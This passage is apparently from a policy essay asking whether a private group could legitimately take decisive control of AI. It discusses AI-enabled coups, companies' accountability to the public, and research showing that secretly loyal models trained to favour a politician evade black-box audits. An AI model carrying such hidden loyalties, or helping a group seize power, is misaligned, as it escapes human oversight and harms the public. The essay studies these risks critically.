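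This is a good argument against anybody who treats the present situation as neutral. A developer who endangers everyone has already changed the terms on which people live together, and so can't complain that a ban would change them. The argument also weakens the developer's claim to be left alone. People don't have a right to keep explosives in a flat just because their neighbours never signed an agreement against it, and a neighbour who gets rid of the explosives hasn't wronged the owner much.

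It doesn't follow that the neighbour may now inspect every flat in the building and decide who can own a gas cooker, since most of the residents never had any explosives. Similarly, a pivotal act would restrict many people who have put nobody at risk, such as the staff of a weather service that needs new chips, and the recklessness of a few companies gives the group no claim against those people. Endangering people without their consent and ruling them without their consent are separate wrongs. A group could end the first by committing the second, and that might even be worth it, but the farmer in Kenya would still not have agreed to either.

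The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that imposing a risk may not always require each person's consent, since nobody could drive a car if it did, but does require a fair public procedure for deciding which risks people may impose. The symmetry between the AI race and the pivotal act would then count against both, because the race has mostly gone ahead without such a procedure and the pivotal act would too.

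The group probably shares responsibility for the race, too. To be in a position to act, it must have been among the leaders, and its progress probably pushed its rivals to hurry. Any complaint the farmer has about the race is therefore partly against the group. Its attempt to take control would also create new risks, because the AI it relies on might not obey. The farmer might reasonably want somebody to stop the companies, and she might even choose this one to do it, but that they have all ignored her so far is a poor reason to let one of them choose on her behalf.

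## Who could hold the group to account afterwards?

Few people ever consented to their government, but many can vote it out. A group that took control of AI without people's consent might likewise hope to gain some legitimacy by answering to them afterwards. Critics reply that nobody could sanction, overrule or remove the group. However, accountability has several parts, and some would last longer than others.

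The members of a village gardening club can read the club's bank statements, and if £500 is missing, the treasurer has to explain why at the next meeting. They can make her pay it back, and they can elect somebody else. Her accountability consists of *information* about what she has done, a *duty to answer* for it, the threat of a *sanction*, and the possibility of *removal*. If the members lost the power to sanction or remove her, they might still embarrass her at the meeting, but she would remain in control of the club's money.

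A group with decisive control over AI could publish its rules, list every chip it destroyed and invite journalists in. Its leaders could even take monthly questions from the French parliament, but they would have no enforceable duty to answer, because they could stop coming whenever they wanted. The parliament would mostly know what the group had chosen to tell it. It couldn't punish the group or dismiss its leaders, since a parliament able to do either could also resist the group, whose control would then not be decisive.

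The group might hold elections for its own leadership and respect the results. That would be much better than nothing, but the losers would leave only because they chose to. A president who loses an election usually leaves voluntarily too, but if he refuses, soldiers and officials in a working democracy will stop obeying him on the day his term ends.

### The people who could say no

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has needed soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom could refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet state in August 1991, members of an elite unit they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei observes that even dictatorships are limited by what such people are willing to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025;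 discussed in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025) is largely about what happens when rulers no longer depend on them.

Advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The people in charge of an AI project could also keep its strongest systems to themselves, and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers until they were strong enough to take over. (The report's other main worry, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, is mostly a problem of detection.)

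A rough calculation shows that a plot is much more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If it needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing and telling somebody, the chance that nobody does so is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 82%. Real conspirators don't choose their colleagues at random, so both chances would probably be higher in practice.

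The AI workers don't replace the ninety missing opportunities for someone to refuse, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to respond in the same way. A million of them may offer only one opportunity between them. This could help the public if the developers had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, since all million copies might refuse together, which no army has ever done. But that check would depend on the people who trained the model, and they may be the people it needs to stop.

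Exclusive access also weakens the people outside the group. A regulator with last year's model may be unable to follow what a company is doing with this year's, even if the company hands over all its records. Amodei warns that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". If a group could do that, voting would be a weak check on it even if the votes were counted honestly.

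People have also held rulers to account by going on strike or withholding taxes. A group whose AI systems ran its factories and earned its income would need neither their work nor their money. In the first months, it might still depend on human electricians and chip engineers, which could give outsiders some influence. But even a well-meaning group would have a strong reason to end this dependence quickly, because a strike at a power station could also end its protection against dangerous AI.

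### A promise nobody could enforce

Soares wants the group to give up control once the danger has passed. People have a *commitment problem* when they want others to rely on a promise that nobody will be able to make them keep. Home buyers avoid this problem because a court will let the bank take the house if they stop paying, so the bank is willing to lend. The group would have a severe commitment problem, since it can carry out its plan only by becoming stronger than every court, army and parliament that might have made it keep its promise.

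Ben Thompson makes this point about international law in general. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he calls it "fake" because laws are only as effective as whoever can enforce them, and no body can enforce international law. That seems too strong, since states keep many treaties out of habit or because they want others to keep theirs. But those reasons depend on having to deal with the other states again, and a group that no state could resist would need their goodwill much less.

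The group could keep control indefinitely without breaking its promise to hand over power, as long as it remained worried about what would follow. Suppose it undertakes to hand over once the yearly risk of catastrophe under its successors would stay below one in a thousand. It would have to estimate that risk itself, and its estimate would depend on how much it trusted the governments that would take over. It acted in the first place because it didn't trust them. Even honest leaders could review the matter every year for thirty years and conclude each time that the world wasn't ready.

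The obvious remedy is to give outsiders the power to end the group's control. For instance, the machines that destroy unauthorised chips could shut themselves down unless a council of governments renewed their permission every six months. The council could then end the group's rule just by not renewing it. This would solve the problem if it worked, but the group would no longer have decisive control, and the council could end the ban while the danger was still there. A group willing to accept that risk could probably have gone to the council in the first place. It would also still know how to build machines that run without the council's permission.

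The group could instead build an AI that stops enforcing the ban on a fixed date, whatever its makers say by then. That would protect people if the group changed its mind about ending the ban, provided they could check that the AI worked that way. But somebody would have to pick the date before knowing how long the danger would last.

The members could also watch one another. If any five of nine leaders could remove another, an ambitious individual would have trouble taking over. But they would be accountable only to one another, and all nine would lose power at the handover, so they would share a reason to delay it. New leaders would also eventually replace those who had promised to hand over power. Some temporary rulers have kept their word when nobody could have forced them to, so the promise has some value, but the public would have no other assurance that the group would keep it.

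### What a board could do

Since so little would work afterwards, a check on the group has to work before the seizure is complete. Much of that check would have to come from the company's own directors and staff, who are closest to the decision. Amodei has doubts about how well companies can govern themselves. In the same January 2026 essay, he ranks those who might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. After them, he writes, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", which he admits is awkward for a chief executive to say.

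Amodei places companies below states because they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. This is reassuring only while somebody can act on the suspicion. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough. He suggests that companies could publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, and not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways. The second promise may be more useful here, because someone preparing a seizure would probably have to break it well before taking control. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that a few weeks later he described power as concentrating in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident".

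Anthropic's structure became clearer in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's article that month, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They keep that vote even if they give away most of their other shares, as they have pledged to do. Their control ends once the number of co-founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

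The trust could elect directors who would dismiss a chief executive acting alone, and it has no shareholdings of its own to protect. But the trustees would have to find out in time, and in the scenario the whole operation may take only weeks. The new chief executive would also need control of the computers, and a board vote wouldn't provide it if the company's AI took orders from whoever held certain passwords.

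The founders' share could also help if most of the founders opposed the plan. If they supported it, no coalition of ordinary shareholders could outvote them, so the share that protects the company from investors who want quick profits would also protect the plan. The trust could still replace directors, but the case for a pivotal act is that it would save humanity, and conscientious trustees who believed the company's evidence might feel obliged to allow it. They would be more likely to stop a greedy or reckless seizure of power than a sincere one. The public doesn't elect the trustees, and a majority of the world's people couldn't remove one.

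In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its power to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

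OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it couldn't run the company without staff or money. It also hadn't told the employees enough for them to see why they should support it. One can read the episode as a failure of accountability, or as the employees holding the board to account. The employees could reverse the decision because OpenAI needed them. A company whose AI did nearly all its research could manage without 700 employees, so in a similar dispute a few years later the staff might not be able to reinstate or restrain a chief executive.

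### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over whether a company may limit how an elected government uses the company's AI. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI action plan, described the history on EconTalk (2026). In 2024, under President Biden, the department agreed to use Claude for classified work on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find and kill targets with no human involved. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million and kept those terms. A newly confirmed official then objected to them, and the department demanded that the contract allow "all lawful use". Anthropic gave up many of its other restrictions but kept these two.

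In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms from hostile countries. He also announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. That would have cut Anthropic off from the firms that supply its computers, but the order that followed only stopped contractors from using Claude in their military work.

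Thompson's case against Anthropic starts with accountability. Congress passes the laws on surveillance, and the department answers to an elected president. Amodei "is not elected and not accountable to the public", yet he wanted to decide which lawful uses were acceptable. Thompson's next argument, which he calls more brutal, builds on Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, Anthropic is building a power base that could one day rival the US military, and the government will either make the company subservient or destroy it.

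Many readers took this as a defence of the administration. In an interview with TBPN, a technology talk show, Thompson said it was "not a normative article" and that he regretted not saying so in the text. By "intolerable", he said, he meant intolerable to people with power. He wanted Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance. Wiblin (2026) nonetheless complains that Thompson slips from predicting what powerful people will do into telling everyone else to accept it. The complaint is partly right, since Thompson also wrote that he didn't want "a San Francisco executive" making such decisions. But he can prefer that elected officials make them without wanting those officials to ruin a company, and he wrote that he didn't want that.

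He was harsher by June. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, he says Anthropic believes that only it should build the most advanced AI, and he infers that its leaders effectively want "power over everything and everyone". That is a large conclusion to draw from a belief he attributes to them. A company can want strict rules for everybody without wanting to make them itself, as Amodei's requests for legislation suggest.

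Ball is more worried about the state. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he grants that the administration had a point, because Anthropic's terms felt to him more like policy, which a legislature should make, than like the technical limits contractors often attach to what they sell, such as the conditions in which a fighter jet is safe to fly. He thinks the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms. But it had agreed to them twice, and it could have cancelled the contract when it changed its mind. He sees the attempt to punish the company as an attack on private property. By the same logic, he argues, the military could demand everyone's Google searches and treat Google as an enemy for refusing. He also warns against assuming that democratic control of AI is the same as government control.

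The public may not have sided with the government. In a poll Wiblin cites, almost twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to be able to limit how the military uses their products as wanted to leave that decision to the military. This weakens the claim that Amodei's refusal defied the people, though it doesn't make him anyone's representative.

The courts have since disagreed. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in a separate case about a different rule, so the department can keep removing Claude from its systems. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing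 national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

Whichever court was right, both sides had to explain themselves to judges who could rule against them. The department had to defend an order it would probably have preferred not to discuss. Anthropic lost military business and could only appeal, whereas a company with decisive control could have ignored the order.

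### Refusing to sell and ruling

Anthropic's refusal left the department free to buy from another company, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the same day that the government broke with Anthropic. To control the department's policy on mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had to stop it from using anyone's AI for that purpose. Similarly, a printer who turns down a political leaflet isn't a censor, because the author can take it to another printer, but the author could reasonably call him one if he owned every press in the country.

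Thompson's complaint about an unelected executive gets stronger as the government has fewer other suppliers. Until recently, Claude was the only model of its kind that the department could use for classified work, which gave Anthropic's terms more force than they would have had in an ordinary market. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and the dispute suggests another reason to do so. A government with three suppliers can let one refuse without feeling it has lost control of its army, so it has less reason to punish the refusal. After a pivotal act, the government would have no other supplier, and the group would also stop it from building its own AI.

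It also matters whether the customer knows about a restriction. Ball says OpenAI chose to rely on technical safeguards, so that its system could recognise a request for mass surveillance and decline it. If the department knows this when it signs, the safeguard is much like a clause in the contract. But a company that builds in a refusal without telling the customer takes away control the customer thinks it has. Katsas's concern was about changes to Claude's design, which a customer might not see. A contract can't do much about a change that nobody notices, though Wiblin points out that Anthropic's contract didn't let it cut the military off suddenly.

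None of this makes the government a safe alternative, and Ball's worry is compatible with Thompson's. In nonplus's estimates, most of the risk that a few people end up in control involves a head of government. A state that can ruin any company for refusing its demands has removed one of the checks on itself.

### Selling what the company uses itself

Cotra wants to keep alternatives available by requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. She argues that outsiders will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have them. Under her rule, a company couldn't spend a year working with a system that no auditor, rival or government could use. Buyers would learn what the model could do, and a government that bought it would have a better chance of stopping the company from taking over.

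The rule would probably need to cover how many copies of the model each side can run and when each side gets access. A company could sell a regulator a thousand copies while running ten million itself, and the regulator would be outmatched even though both had the same AI. If automated research ran ten times as fast as today's, a company whose staff used a model for six weeks before it went on sale would have had more than a year's worth of progress, at today's pace, to itself.

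Cotra's rule also conflicts with safety. A model that can help the police catch criminals may also help someone make a pathogen, and the rule would let anyone buy it. The company could add safeguards for outside customers, but if it kept a version without them for its own staff, it would again have a model that nobody else could get. If it judged the model too dangerous to sell at all, it would have to stop using it. That would slow the company down, which someone who fears a careless race might welcome, but it could also stop its safety researchers from studying the model. One reader of Cotra's post asked whether it wouldn't be better to prevent AI from becoming able to automate AI research. Another reader thought governments would more likely take over the companies and control how they train their models, which would raise Ball's worry again.

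The dispute with the Department of War raises a problem that Cotra doesn't discuss. A duty to sell to anyone seems to include a duty to sell to the military, so the rule would need to specify whether the company may still forbid certain uses. If it couldn't forbid any, it would have to help with mass surveillance whenever the law allowed it. But a company with an unlimited right to set terms could make them so strict that nobody could use the model to check on the company. One compromise would let the company set limits on use as long as they applied to every customer and to its own staff. Anthropic could then keep its two restrictions, but it couldn't ban everyone else from using Claude to attack data centres while allowing itself to do so.

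## Can outsiders verify what the group wants?

If a company had to sell every model it used, outsiders would learn what its AI can do, but not what its leaders intended to do with it. In ordinary politics, voters can manage without knowing a candidate's intentions very well because they can later remove someone they misjudged. Nobody could remove a group with decisive control, so people would have to judge its intentions correctly before it took control.

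An outsider would need to know what the leaders want now, whether they would still want it once nobody could stop them, who would take over from them, and whom the AI obeys. Good evidence on one of these may not help with the others. A chief executive might describe her present aims truthfully but be wrong about how power would change her. She might have no say in who runs the company after her death, and she might not know that one of her engineers has trained the AI to take orders from him.

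### What a declaration is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks a group is 90% likely to be trustworthy, meaning that it would use decisive control only to prevent a catastrophe and would then give it up. The group publishes a statement promising to do this. Both a trustworthy group and an untrustworthy one that wanted to be left alone would publish such a statement, so it isn't evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 90%.

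An audit is better evidence if untrustworthy groups find it harder to pass. Suppose 900 of 1,000 groups are trustworthy, and that 95% of trustworthy groups pass the audit, as do 30% of untrustworthy ones. Then 855 of the 885 groups that pass are trustworthy, so passing raises the probability that a group is trustworthy from 90% to about 97%. Failing would be more informative, since only 45 of the 115 groups that fail are trustworthy, or about 39%.

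The audit becomes less informative once groups learn how to pass it. If 80% of untrustworthy groups passed, a pass would raise the estimated chance that a group is trustworthy only from 90% to about 91%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 50%, suspecting that people who want to seize control are less likely to be trustworthy, would reach only 76% after a group passed the original audit.

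An audit covers only the people in charge at the time. If there is a 2% chance each year that control passes to someone worse, perhaps because a leader dies or loses an internal struggle, the chance of this happening within 30 years is about 45% (1 − 0.98^30). A perfect audit at the start wouldn't change that figure. Giving up control after five years would cut it to just under 10%, so a group that means well has a strong reason to do so early.

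The calculation assumes that a bad successor stays in power. Suppose instead that a country has the same 2% yearly chance of getting a bad leader, but its voters have a 25% chance each year of removing one. If it starts with a good leader, the chance that a bad one is in office never rises above about 7%, so voters don't need to know much about what their leaders want.

### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

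In 2017 the founders of OpenAI had to judge one another's aims. OpenAI was a nonprofit, and they were planning a for-profit company to raise the money they needed to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. Elon Musk, the largest funder, wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, he would have appointed four members of a 12-member board, and Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk expected the board to grow until he had about a quarter of the influence, and he thought he should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed him.

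On 20 September Sutskever replied on behalf of himself and Brockman, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they feared he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". They pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he said he hated the job. They also disagreed with his claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because once the company was close to AGI it would matter far more than any individual in it.

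Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and concluded that it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they didn't understand Altman's "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve, and that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They also admitted that they hadn't pressed the question of control because they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years drive their decisions. So after nearly two years of working together, two of the four founders couldn't tell what the other two wanted, and had only just recognized their own motives. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and he left the board in 2018.

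OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and did so while Musk was suing it, but Musk gave his own account when the case came to trial in 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* reports his testimony that initial control made sense because he was providing almost all the money, and that he would have lost it as other investors joined. Altman agreed that Musk had promised this, but Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that Musk wouldn't sign a contract to that effect.

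If that is true, the refusal is better evidence than the promise, because someone who planned to keep control would be less willing to sign. But it isn't conclusive, because people turn down contracts for many reasons, and Altman was defending himself against Musk in court. Altman also had a more general reason for doubt. According to the broadcaster KION, he testified that, in his experience of startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company.

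The founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. According to Altman, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much but might pass it on to his children. Even someone who trusted Musk completely would not have known what his successor would want.

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The trial couldn't establish what Musk would have done if he had gained control.

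Court testimony raised new questions about Altman. He said OpenAI's founders didn't think any one person could control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". But *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, and answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was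 completely trustworthy.

An outsider can't easily tell whether Murati or Altman is right. If Murati is right, one of the most senior people in the company couldn't rely on what its head told her about a safety check. If Altman is right, several close colleagues badly misjudged a man they had worked with for years. Either way, the public, which has never met him, is unlikely to judge him any better. Most of this came out only because a lawsuit forced people to testify and hand over their messages, years after the events.

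### Does power change people?

Soares trusts alignment researchers partly because they are humble about imposing their values. Their humility is less reassuring if power tends to make people selfish, and the experimental evidence on whether it does is mixed.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, researchers at the University of Lausanne tested the idea with games played for real money. They recruited people at a Swiss university and, in the first study, chose some of them at random to be leaders, so the leaders weren't just people who seek power (GovExec, 2014). Each leader alone decided how much money everyone got, and could take a larger payout only by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers the leaders had and how much freedom they had in choosing.

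In that study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom made more of these selfish choices. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders' behaviour over time. The Lausanne researchers found that honest people made fewer selfish choices at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone.

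The finding about honesty matters most here, because outsiders can judge a group only by its early conduct, and a group that behaved impeccably in its first year might not in its tenth. But the finding comes from an experiment in which people played for modest sums, which is very different from running the world's AI policy.

Other researchers have looked for similar effects and not found them. *When those who know do share* reports five experiments with 1,305 people, in which power did not make participants less willing to share information with their group. Two of the five were large repeats of an earlier one, which makes the paper a useful check. Many studies of power only try to make people feel powerful, for example by having them recall a time when they were in charge. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, and in two of them such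 methods failed to change how powerful people felt. This is a problem for research that relies on those methods, but less of a problem for the Lausanne experiments, which gave leaders actual control over other people's money.

The related claim that high social status is linked to selfish behaviour has also fared poorly when tested. *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) repeated two well-known field studies that had reported this link and did not find it, though people can have high status without having power over anyone.

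A different explanation for dishonesty among the powerful is that dishonest people are better at getting power. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. It predicts that the connection between power and bad conduct will be strongest where people put themselves forward or compete for promotion, and weaker where they take turns. If that is right, the heads of AI companies are a worrying group to choose from, because none of them got the job through rotation.

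A leader's behaviour can change with power even if their character doesn't. Someone who has always obeyed the law may respect it or may only fear prison, and it's hard to tell which until prison is no longer a threat. A defender could argue that if power doesn't change people much, it would be enough to pick the right people, but they would be hard to identify, and the public wouldn't be choosing them.

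### Whom does the AI obey?

Even a well-intentioned group would need to be sure that its AI was working for it. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve particular people. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, who pretends to put the law and the good of society first while advancing somebody else's interests. An AI workforce that openly takes orders from one person is also dangerous, but colleagues can at least see the arrangement and object to it.

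Forethought thinks the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from the leaders of AI projects, though foreign governments or dishonest employees might also create them. A chief executive who has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no other human would have to know. That generation could help build the one after it. A later auditor might find that every employee sincerely denied that anything was wrong.

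Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sophisticated secret loyalties from two simpler kinds of tampering. One gives a model a general political slant, which ordinary testing will probably reveal, and the other makes it misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger and works out for itself how to help whoever it secretly serves in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time weren't capable of this but that models might be soon. AI has improved quickly since then, so their judgement may already be out of date.

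In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well auditors could detect a model's secret loyalty. They trained fairly small models to favour a certain politician in narrow circumstances and to act as normal assistants otherwise. They then audited the models by conversing with them and prompting them in various ways, without looking at how they worked internally.

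When the auditors didn't know whom the model served, none of the five standard techniques exposed the loyalty. An automated auditing system couldn't reliably tell the disloyal models from ordinary ones either. Telling the auditors the circumstances in which the model would misbehave didn't help. Telling them the politician's name helped a little, but the most successful technique still worked in only 17% of attempts on the model where it did best.

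An audit of this type provides about as much evidence as a declaration. If loyal and disloyal models pass equally often, passing is no evidence of loyalty, and an outsider who was 90% confident before the audit should remain so after it.

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they checked the training data. An AI monitor that read samples of the data could pick out the planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though less precisely as that share fell. They also cite earlier work in which researchers recovered hidden objectives by examining a model's internals. So secret loyalties can sometimes be detected, but an outsider would need much more than a chance to talk to the model.

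A company would have to give its auditors the training data and the model's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. The auditors would also have to confirm that the data were complete and that the model they had inspected was the one the company was running. They would need to repeat the audit, because the company could retrain the model after it passed. A company's willingness to accept all this would be real evidence about it, since a company with something to hide would find it much harder to agree. No company has to agree at present, and a group with decisive control could end the audits.

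Banerjee and Aarne assume that nobody may ever be certain of an AI's loyalties, so as a partial solution they suggest watching it while it works and blocking anything harmful. This is sensible for a government that buys AI from a company. It would help the public less after a pivotal act, when the group would run both the AI and the monitor.

### Rules a company writes for its own AI

Companies can also publish the rules their models are supposed to follow, so that outsiders at least know what to check. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" of about 80 pages that it uses in training Claude. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

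Anthropic's published instructions tell Claude to refuse to help with a coup, even if Anthropic asks. If Claude reliably followed that instruction, the company could not use it to carry out a coup, whatever its leaders wanted. Outsiders can test whether Claude refuses by giving it invented scenarios in which the company asks for such help. An engineer whose manager told her to train this refusal out of the next model would also know that something was wrong, and she could cite the published instruction when she complained.

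In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay for the California Law Review Online, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) gives Anthropic credit for its constitution but doesn't think it can replace public institutions. He points out that the constitution covers only the company's general-access models. Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", so the comparison with the conscientious soldier may not apply to the models the military uses. A company carrying out a pivotal act would also probably use a specialised internal model, and testing the public one wouldn't reveal how that model behaves.

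Abiri's deeper complaint is that transparency doesn't make Anthropic's rules legitimate, because the people who can read them had no part in deciding them. He recalls that in 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for a model. Their principles overlapped with the company's by roughly half, and the model trained on them showed less social bias and performed equally well on other tests. He objects that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention this work. The experiment shows that public input is feasible, though a thousand Americans couldn't authorise rules for everybody else.

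In the Lawfare article *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object to Anthropic calling its document for Claude a "constitution". Under a state's constitution, different people write, enforce and interpret the laws, whereas Anthropic does all three for Claude and can revise the document whenever it likes. They point out that Anthropic recently removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy what it had presented as a binding commitment to stop developing certain dangerous models even if rivals pulled ahead. They also quote Anthropic's own researchers, who warn that models' strategies are "inscrutable" to their developers and that models don't always reveal their real reasoning. Anthropic may therefore be sincere about the character it wants Claude to have and still not know whether Claude has it.

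Suzanne Nossel sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she proposes a similar independent body for Claude, along with rights for users and a way to appeal. She admits that her own board is imperfect and has sharply limited powers. Such a body could publish its reasoning and embarrass a company that broke its own rules, but it would be much less useful against a company that no longer minded embarrassment.

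The rule is also hard to apply, because somebody has to decide which concentrations of power are illegitimate. A group that sincerely believed in a pivotal act would tell its AI that it was saving humanity and that no legitimate body could act in time. To follow the rule, the AI would have to reject an argument that has persuaded some intelligent people. If the AI might accept the argument instead, outsiders would have to predict whether it would.

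### AI that obeys the law

Cotra proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The appeal is that the law is harder for a company to rewrite than its own constitution, because the law is public, made by a legislature, and interpreted by courts. Destroying other people's chips is illegal almost everywhere, so a law-abiding AI would refuse to do it without having to judge legitimacy. Outsiders would also need to know much less about the leaders, because the AI would refuse illegal orders whatever the leaders intended.

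The law has gaps, however. A company that bought up most of the world's advanced chips might break no law, and an AI skilled at lobbying could help it get new laws passed. Countries also disagree about what is legal. If the AI followed the law of the company's own country, it might help that country's government do things to foreigners that the foreigners' own laws forbid. And a ruler who controls the legislature can make nearly anything legal, so this idea offers less protection against heads of state than against chief executives.

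Cotra recognises that outsiders would still have to check that the AI obeyed the law and wasn't secretly loyal to someone. But checking an AI against published laws is easier than predicting what a dozen executives will want in ten years.

A group planning a pivotal act can't reassure outsiders by letting them verify that its AI obeys the law. To attack its rivals' hardware without public authorisation, the group needs an AI that will break the law when told to. If outsiders instead verified that the AI obeyed the group, they would still need to know what the group wanted. An AI that refuses to help with illegitimate seizures of power would also be unusable for the attack, unless the group could show that its own seizure was legitimate, which is the point in dispute.

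### Impossible, or only out of reach?

Finding out whom an AI obeys looks like a problem that research could solve well enough to be useful. Banerjee and Aarne say all the main defences are significantly underdeveloped and think certainty may never come, but people could do a lot without it. In the invented example, passing an audit that only 1% of untrustworthy groups could pass would raise the estimate from 90% to 99.9%. Nobody has such an audit today. It would need access that companies don't now have to give, and it would have to happen before a seizure, while the auditors could still insist on it. A group that relied on surprise could hardly let auditors in beforehand.

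The leaders' present aims are harder to establish. Emails, contracts and sworn testimony are evidence, and a refusal to sign something can be revealing. But OpenAI's founders had far better access to one another than any auditor would have, and they still disagreed about who was trustworthy.

No audit could settle how decisive control over AI would affect a particular person, because nobody has ever had it. Experiments might improve estimates of how often power makes people worse, but they couldn't show that a particular chief executive would be an exception. The only direct test would be to give her that control and observe how she used it.

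Outsiders cannot yet inspect the intentions of the group's future leaders, because whoever leads it in thirty years may still be at school. The group could publish rules for choosing successors, and outsiders could study them, but the rules would bind only as long as the people in charge chose to follow them.

In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman couldn't be sure what Musk would do with absolute control, so they stopped trying to find out and asked for a structure in which nobody would have it.

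## Can an emergency give the group a right to act?

Sutskever and Brockman could hold out for a better structure in 2017 because nobody expected an imminent catastrophe. A group that does expect one may feel it has no time to do the same. Its defenders can admit that nobody consented to its rule, that it would answer to nobody and that outsiders can't check its aims, and still argue that the emergency gives it a right to act.

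An emergency can excuse an act, meaning the act was wrong but the person who did it deserves little or no blame. It can justify the act, meaning it wasn't wrong. Or it can give someone authority, meaning other people have a duty to obey them. Estlund thinks a plane crash gives the flight attendant this authority. Many emergencies justify an act without giving anyone authority.

### A cabin in a storm

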